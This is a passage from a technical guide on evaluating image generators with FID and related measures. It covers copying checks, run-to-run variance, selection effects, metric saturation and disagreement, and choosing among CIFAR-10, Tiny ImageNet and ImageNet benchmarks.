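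Stein and colleagues also tested a measure from an early version of FLD, the percentage of bell curves that were too narrow. It was 10.1 per cent for Residual Flow, a weak generator that copied little, and 0.7 per cent for PFGM++. The later generalisation gap is calculated differently, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to rely on FLD alone. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copied images directly, even though this takes more work and some tuning.

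### Images per class and near-duplicates

Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, which should delay copying in an unconditional model. But a class-conditional model generating a goldfish can draw on only 500 goldfish images, compared with 5,000 images for a frog in CIFAR-10. Merger and Goldt note that conditioning can be understood as reducing the number of training images that contribute to a sample, which leaves more of them isolated. Copying on Tiny ImageNet is therefore most likely in varied classes, though no published test seems to have measured this.

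Near-duplicates within the training set encourage copying. Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets also raise the baseline, which is the rate at which real test photographs are flagged as copies. By Barz and Denzler's count, about 3 per cent of CIFAR-10's test photographs have a close match in the training set, so a search could flag up to that share of them. A generator with 1 per cent of its samples flagged would then seem more original than the test set. Using ciFAIR-10 removes most of this problem.

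### A copying check for each dataset

For CIFAR-10, a reasonable check goes as follows:

1. Find near-duplicates in the training images and record them as groups, so that two copies of the same picture count once.
2. Draw at least 100,000 samples with the settings used for the published FID. If a generator copies a particular image once in 100,000 samples, this gives a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and a million samples make it almost certain.
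3. Compare every sample with every image the generator trained on, and with its mirror image, using pixel distances and the 50-neighbour criterion.
4. Repeat the search with SSCD or DINOv2 features to find shifted and recoloured copies.
5. Run both searches on the ciFAIR-10 test photographs and note how many they flag.
6. Look at the few hundred most suspicious pairs, because smooth backgrounds can still cause false alarms.
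7. Report the share of samples flagged, the number of different training images copied, and the share of test photographs flagged.

The same steps work on Tiny ImageNet with a few changes. The first step should cover all 120,000 images and remove held-out photographs that match a training image. The unlabelled test images work for the baseline, since neither the search nor FLD uses labels. They are also safer if someone has already used the validation images to select a model. The validation and test sets may differ, so the baseline is worth running on both.

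For a class-conditional generator, a second search should compare each sample only with training images of the requested class. Fifty neighbours would be a tenth of a Tiny ImageNet class, and many would have little in common with the sample. Three is a sensible starting point, and is the number Stein and colleagues used for their within-class search on ImageNet. The baseline for this search has to come from the validation set, which has 50 labelled photographs per class. The search across all classes is still necessary, because ImageNet sometimes has the same photograph under two labels, and a generator may copy an image from a class other than the one requested.

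## Comparing scores across papers and choosing a benchmark

Researchers can conclude that one generator's FID beats another's only if the generators had the same task, both scores were measured in the same way, and the gap is larger than chance would produce.

### CIFAR-10 scores since 2017

The table shows how far CIFAR-10 scores have fallen. The 2017 and 2019 scores are for GANs and come from Heusel and colleagues and from Chong and Forsyth, respectively. Most of the others come from a list in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), which introduces DDO, a way of fine-tuning diffusion models. The IPFM scores are from *Overclocking Electrostatic Generative Models* (2025), and the 2026 scores are from *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* and *Geometry-Aware Time Reparameterization for Flow-Map Distillation* (2026). A step is one run of the network.

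| Year | Generator | Steps per image | FID, unconditional | FID, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | GAN | 1 | 24.8 | not given |
| 2019 | BigGAN | 1 | not given | 8.26 |
| 2020 | DDPM (diffusion) | 1,000 | 3.17 | not given |
| 2020 | StyleGAN2-ADA (GAN) | 1 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| 2021 | NCSN++ (diffusion) | 2,000 | 2.20 | not given |
| 2022 | EDM (diffusion) | 35 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| 2024 | SiD²A (distilled diffusion) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
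| 2025 | EDM fine-tuned with DDO | 35 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2025 | IPFM | 4 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| 2026 | Flow matching | 250 | 3.54 | not given |
| 2026 | Flow map | 1 | 6.99 | not given |

The DDO scores seem to be the lowest published so far, although a lower one could easily have gone unnoticed. The 2026 papers in the table used CIFAR-10 to test an idea on a fairly small network, not to break the record.

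Class-conditional models usually score better than unconditional ones, so comparing one paper's class-conditional score with another's unconditional score is unfair. EDM's FID, for example, is 9 per cent lower with class labels. For fast generators, the number of steps matters even more than class labels. One unconditional version of IPFM scored 3.31 with one step, 2.12 with two and 1.75 with four.

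Tiny ImageNet has no similar record. The best score in *Rebooting ACGAN*'s comparison of GANs is 26.8, from 2021, and comparable results for recent diffusion models are hard to find. Researchers who want a second small dataset tend to choose a different one. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* and *Volterra Generative Models via Markovian Lifting* use ImageNet at 64 pixels, and *Geometry-Aware Time Reparameterization for Flow-Map Distillation* uses CelebA faces.

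A new generator with an FID of 20 on Tiny ImageNet would beat that GAN, but this would be weak evidence of progress because an ordinary diffusion model would probably beat the GAN too. Diffusion models score close to 1 on ImageNet at 64 pixels, though with far more training images. Anyone who uses Tiny ImageNet should train at least one current diffusion model on it for comparison.

### Lining up two scores

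EDM's class-conditional CIFAR-10 score varies between papers. The original figure is 1.79, and the DDO researchers got 1.85 when they retested EDM. *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* (2026) reports 1.68, but it used 60,000 samples instead of 50,000 and apparently compared them with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. By the rule that FID's bias is proportional to 1/N, the larger sets should lower even a perfect generator's score by about 0.17. This equals the whole difference between 1.85 and 1.68, which could otherwise be mistaken for a 9 per cent improvement.

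*Volterra Generative Models via Markovian Lifting* is a good example of how to list other people's results. It keeps class-conditional and unconditional scores apart, and if a generator uses a second network for guidance, the paper counts that network's steps separately. It also notes when a paper contains two figures for the same model. For example, the diffusion model GFDM has an FID of 3.77 in its paper's main table and an average of 3.70 in the appendix.

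Differences in training are harder to correct for. *DiffusionBench* (Leng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) retrained six published ImageNet generators with a single program and a newer network design. One model's FID fell from the published 5.26 to 3.64, and another's fell from 8.62 to 5.49 even though the new version was smaller. If a new method scored 4.5, its entire lead over the published 5.26 might therefore come from a better network.

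Comparisons are most convincing when one team trains both methods in the same way. *EmbeddGAN* (Caldwell, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces a GAN's real-or-generated classifier with a network that measures how strongly an image's features depend on whether the image is real or generated. The paper compares this method with three older GANs, which were given the same generator and nearly the same second network, so any difference in scores should come mainly from the training method. Beating these older GANs would not show that the new one is competitive with current generators.

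### Variation between training runs

Retraining a generator with a different random seed changes its FID. In *The FID Lottery*, from June 2026, Dufour measured this on several hundred networks. The main experiment used 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a flow-matching model, trained on class-conditional ImageNet at 256 pixels and differing only in their seeds. Dufour scored ten separate sets of samples from each copy.

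Across the 25 separately trained copies of the model, FID averaged 34.74 with a standard deviation of 0.44, or about 1.3 per cent. Sets of samples from the same copy had a standard deviation of 0.14, so FID varied 3.2 times as much with retraining as with resampling. Many papers base their error bars on resampling alone, which leaves out the larger source of variation.

The seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, and the noise added to them at each step. Varying the noise alone produced 77 per cent of the full spread, the initial weights alone 67 per cent, and the order alone 51 per cent. With all three fixed, rounding differences between GPUs still left the trained networks' weights 5 to 6 per cent apart, but FID barely changed. Publishing the seeds with the code should therefore make a score much easier to reproduce.

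Larger models and longer training didn't remove the variation. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the mean.

Suppose two papers report FIDs of 2.00 and 1.96, each from one training run. A standard deviation of 1.3 per cent is about 0.026 for each score, so the standard deviation of their difference is

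√(0.026² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.037.

The two scores differ by 0.04. Two runs of the same method would differ by at least that much about 28 per cent of the time, so the scores don't show that either method is better.

Dufour advises treating gaps below about 1.3 per cent as inconclusive. That is a minimum, because 1.3 per cent is the standard deviation of one score and the difference between two scores varies more. Two standard deviations of the difference come to about 3.7 per cent, which fits the stricter threshold of 3 to 4 per cent that Dufour gives for calling a gain real. With N training runs of each method, the threshold becomes

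2 × 1.3% × √(2/N),

or about 2.1 per cent with three runs of each, 1.6 per cent with five and 1.2 per cent with ten.

By this standard, Duong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 score of 3.48 is not clearly better than the 3.59 they got for flow matching. The 3.1 per cent gap is about 1.7 standard deviations.

*Learning When to Denoise* (2026) gives a harder case from ImageNet, where its model's FID averaged 1.023 over three sets of samples and a rival's averaged 1.056. The new model's worst score was better than the rival's best, so it clearly has the lower FID of the two trained models. But with a retraining spread of 1.3 per cent, the gap is again only about 1.7 standard deviations, so the scores are weaker evidence that the new method would still score better if both models were trained again.

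### How far the 1.3 per cent applies to CIFAR-10

Dufour tested only one family of models on one dataset and doesn't claim that 1.3 per cent applies universally. CIFAR-10 seems to have no study of similar size, but several smaller results give some idea of the variation.

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, the CIFAR-10 models trained with wrong labels had FIDs of 3.68, 3.66, 3.66 and 3.62 as the number of errors increased. More errors are unlikely to have improved the images, so the 1.6 per cent fall in FID is probably chance. A fall of that size would fit a standard deviation in FID of roughly 1 per cent.

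Other results suggest a wider spread. *Inflationary Flows* (2024) trained a diffusion model with four different seeds on AFHQv2, a dataset of animal faces, and got average FIDs of 16.41, 15.63, 16.53 and 15.64. Their standard deviation is 3 per cent of their mean, although four runs are too few for a precise estimate.

One-step models may vary even more. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* compares two ways of training a fast generator to imitate a slower one. With a single step, the two methods are essentially the same, yet they scored 11.21 and 12.20 on CIFAR-10, a difference of 9 per cent. The researchers attribute this to how training happened to proceed.

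For CIFAR-10, 1.3 per cent is a reasonable guess for a well-tuned diffusion model but probably too low for a one-step model. CIFAR-10 models need little enough compute that researchers can train one several times and measure the figure instead of guessing.

### Reporting the best run or checkpoint

Picking the lowest of several scores makes a method look better even if all the models are equally good. The lowest of ten random scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.3 per cent, reporting the best of ten training runs would lower an FID of 2.00 by about 0.04, which equals the gap in the worked example.

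Choosing among checkpoints, the copies saved during one run, has a similar effect. Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly on CIFAR-10, but the random variation between sets of samples gives a lower limit. BigGAN's score varied by about 0.6 per cent between sets, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 0.9 per cent better than it is. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with new samples removes this error but keeps any real advantage.

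The record CIFAR-10 scores involved a lot of selection. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO) trains a diffusion model to give its training images a higher probability than a frozen copy of the model does, and to give the copy's samples a lower one. In each round, DDO picked the best model from many settings and checkpoints and used it as the frozen copy for the next round, continuing for dozens of rounds.

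The method clearly works, because the first round alone lowered EDM's unconditional FID from 1.97 to 1.72, far more than selection could explain. The final 1.38 is harder to interpret because, if the researchers chose each model by its FID against the training images, as is usual, repeated selection may have favoured models that fit those images. It would be worth checking whether this generator copies training images.

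Luck also affects claims about training speed. The luckiest of Dufour's largest models needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. A comparison of single runs could therefore show a twofold speedup that is due only to luck.

### Has FID run out of room?

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, argue that FID no longer measures progress on ImageNet at 256 pixels. ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators score below 1.5, but people can still easily tell their images from photographs.

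However, the validation photographs' score of 1.68 is a rather lenient target. In Vashist and colleagues' baseline, 50,000 random training photographs scored 0.85. Part of the difference may arise because Inception was trained on those photographs but not on the validation set, and the two papers may also have used different code. A generator that scores 1.4 does better than the validation photographs but may still be measurably worse than a perfect copy of the training distribution.

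To include faults that Inception misses, Yang and colleagues use several feature networks. For each one, they calculate

distance from generated images to training images / distance from validation images to training images,

then average the ratios. Real validation photographs score 1 by definition. With six networks, the best generator in the paper scored 1.89, so it was still clearly distinguishable from real data.

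On CIFAR-10, a perfect generator should have an FID of about 1.0 under the usual procedure. EDM's unconditional score in 2022 was 1.97, and DDO's is 1.38. At a score of 1.38, two single runs need to differ by about 0.05 to be distinguishable, so FID can detect only about seven more improvements before scores reach 1.0.

The DINOv2 distance leaves more room for improvement than FID, because even PFGM++ is still far from the baseline for real photographs. CIFAR-10 is therefore not solved, although its FIDs are close to saturated.

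### When FID and other measures disagree

Vashist and colleagues scored about 30 ImageNet generators in November 2026 and found several pairs that FID ranks differently from other measures. In each row below, the first generator has the better FID. Lower is better in every column, and the Chamfer distances are multiplied by 100.

| Generators | FID | DINOv2 distance | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
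|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L / iMF-XL | 1.24 / 1.48 | 213 / 139 | 69.0 / 61.7 | 57.1 / 54.5 |
| iMF-XL / DiT-XL | 1.48 / 1.92 | 139 / 109 | 61.7 / 58.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 |
| Priming-L / DiT-XL | 0.93 / 1.92 | 88 / 109 | 60.7 / 58.0 | 54.1 / 53.9 |
| BigGAN / IMM, one step | 6.67 / 8.11 | 743 / 384 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 70.7 / 60.0 |

DiT-XL, a diffusion model, takes 250 steps in this comparison, while the other generators take one. Vashist and colleagues conclude that fast generators still perform worse than slower ones, despite having better FIDs.

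Vashist and colleagues emphasise that Drifting-L is worse than iMF-XL on every measure except FID, but those other measures all use DINOv2 features, so they are not fully independent of each other. The disagreement is mostly between FID's feature network and DINOv2, and there are no human ratings of these models to settle it. The comparison between Priming-L and DiT-XL is different because two measures that both use DINOv2 disagree.

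CIFAR-10 has similar cases among its best generators, such as StyleGAN-XL and LSGM-ODE, which FID and human judges rank in opposite orders.

### Training on the test

FID becomes less informative once researchers train generators to minimise it. Such training was long impractical because computing FID takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a network can process in one training step. Yang and colleagues solved this by storing the features of recent samples. They compute FID over all the stored features but use only the newest thousand or so images to adjust the network.

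Vashist and colleagues later scored two of these generators before and after this extra training:

| Generator | Steps | FID | DINOv2 distance | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 111 | 59.9 |
| pMF-H trained on FID | 1 | 0.39 | 68 | 57.5 |
| JiT-H | 99 | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 |
| JiT-H trained on FID | 1 | 0.39 | 124 | 61.7 |

All three measures improved for pMF-H, so the training did more than exploit quirks of Inception. But FID fell by 80 per cent and the DINOv2 distance by only 38 per cent. JiT-H became much faster and its FID improved about as much, but the other two measures got worse. Generators with an FID of 0.39 can evidently differ considerably in quality.

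*AdvFD* (2026) calls this problem "Fréchet hacking" and tries to limit it by adding a set of features that changes as the generator improves. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) lists generators trained on Fréchet distances separately. CIFAR-10 comparisons should do the same, since training on Fréchet distances doesn't require large images.

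### The case for small benchmarks

The main argument for small datasets is that experiments on them need less compute. Chrabaszcz and colleagues estimate that experiments with small classifiers on shrunken images can need up to 100 times less compute than larger experiments. For generators, that saving is best used to train each method several times, which few people have the compute to do on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

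Small datasets also make controlled comparisons easier. *Geometry-Aware Time Reparameterization for Flow-Map Distillation* trained one-step generators with and without a new way of spacing the points in time between noise and image. The change lowered FID from 8.57 to 6.99 on CIFAR-10 (18 per cent) and from 6.19 to 4.64 on CelebA faces at 64 pixels (25 per cent). Gains this large are hard to attribute to chance, especially when they appear on two datasets. Neither score is close to the record, but the comparison only tests whether the new spacing helps.

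The same goes for a proof of concept such as Duong and colleagues'. It doesn't have to show that the method would work on large images, though critics are right that a good CIFAR-10 score is weak evidence of that.

### Do results carry over?

Results on CIFAR-10 carry over fairly well to ImageNet at 64 pixels. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* lists class-conditional scores on both datasets for six methods:

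| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DDO | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| SiD²A | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| CTM | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| EDM | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| R3GAN | 1.96 | 2.09 |

Of the 15 pairs of methods, 13 are in the same order on both datasets. Both exceptions involve CTM, which beats EDM and StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10 but loses to them on ImageNet. This may somewhat overstate how well the two datasets agree in general, because researchers adjusted the networks for each dataset, and methods that failed on ImageNet are less likely to appear in such a list.

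Small differences between methods are less likely to hold on another dataset. In *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration*, the one-step method that scored 9 per cent worse on CIFAR-10 scored better on ImageNet. The two methods are nearly identical with one step, so neither result is much evidence of which is better.

Some evidence also suggests that training settings carry over to larger generators. Dufour trained about 400 networks of four sizes, using a technique designed to keep the best learning rate constant as networks get wider. With guidance tuned for each model, the best rate was about the same at every size, and several neighbouring rates did equally well. All the models used 256-pixel images, so the experiment doesn't show whether settings also carry over from small images to large ones.

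*DiffusionBench*, from June 2026, tests whether ImageNet results predict how well a method generates images from text. Leng and colleagues trained 21 models on ImageNet and on captioned images, changing little between the two except the data and the way the network receives its instructions. The models differed mainly in how they compress images before the diffusion process. Three automatic tests measured how well the generated images matched written prompts.

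The correlations between ImageNet FID and the three prompt scores were between −0.38 and −0.58. Lower FIDs and higher prompt scores are better, so these negative correlations mean that models with better FIDs tended to follow prompts better. However, FID accounted for only 14 to 34 per cent of the variation in prompt scores. One model with an FID of 1.86 scored 0.535 on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear, while another with a worse FID of 2.46 scored 0.633.

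ImageNet results can still help predict text-to-image results. Most of the 21 models had FIDs between about 1.4 and 3, and correlations are usually weaker within such a narrow range. Leng and colleagues found that broad groups of methods ranked in the same order on both tasks. They left the much weaker pixel-based models out of the main calculation because including them would have inflated the correlation.

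The prompt scores are also unreliable, which lowers the correlation further. When training was doubled, one model's GenEval score fell from 0.675 to 0.625 and another's rose from 0.632 to 0.679. Fine-tuning a third model on a small, carefully chosen dataset raised its score from about 0.55 to 0.90. Leng and colleagues suspect that gains like this partly reflect tuning to the test.

*DiffusionBench* doesn't include CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. But if results on ImageNet at 256 pixels only loosely predict text-to-image results, there is little reason to expect results on 32-pixel images without captions to predict them better. For laboratories that already train on ImageNet, computing requirements are also a weaker reason to skip text-to-image tests than they used to be. A text-to-image run in *DiffusionBench* took about ten hours on 32 high-end GPUs, roughly the same as an ImageNet run, though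 many CIFAR-10 experiments still need only one GPU.

### Which dataset suits which claim

The right dataset depends on what a paper claims. A paper that makes several of these claims needs several datasets.

| Claim | Suitable test | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A new training principle can generate photographs | CIFAR-10, unconditional | A standard method trained with the same network |
| One change improves an existing method | CIFAR-10 and one other small dataset | At least three to five training runs of each version |
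| A generator avoids copying its training images | CIFAR-10 | A direct search for copies, with test photographs as a baseline |
| A method copes with many classes and few images of each | Tiny ImageNet | A current diffusion model trained on the same images, and checks for missing classes |
| A class-conditional method works on a large, varied dataset | ImageNet at 64 pixels | The exact version of the dataset, and equal numbers of samples per class |
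| A generator is among the best at detailed images | ImageNet at 256 pixels | DINOv2 distance, separate measures of quality and diversity, and human ratings |
| A method improves images generated from text | Text-to-image tests | More than one prompt test, and human ratings |
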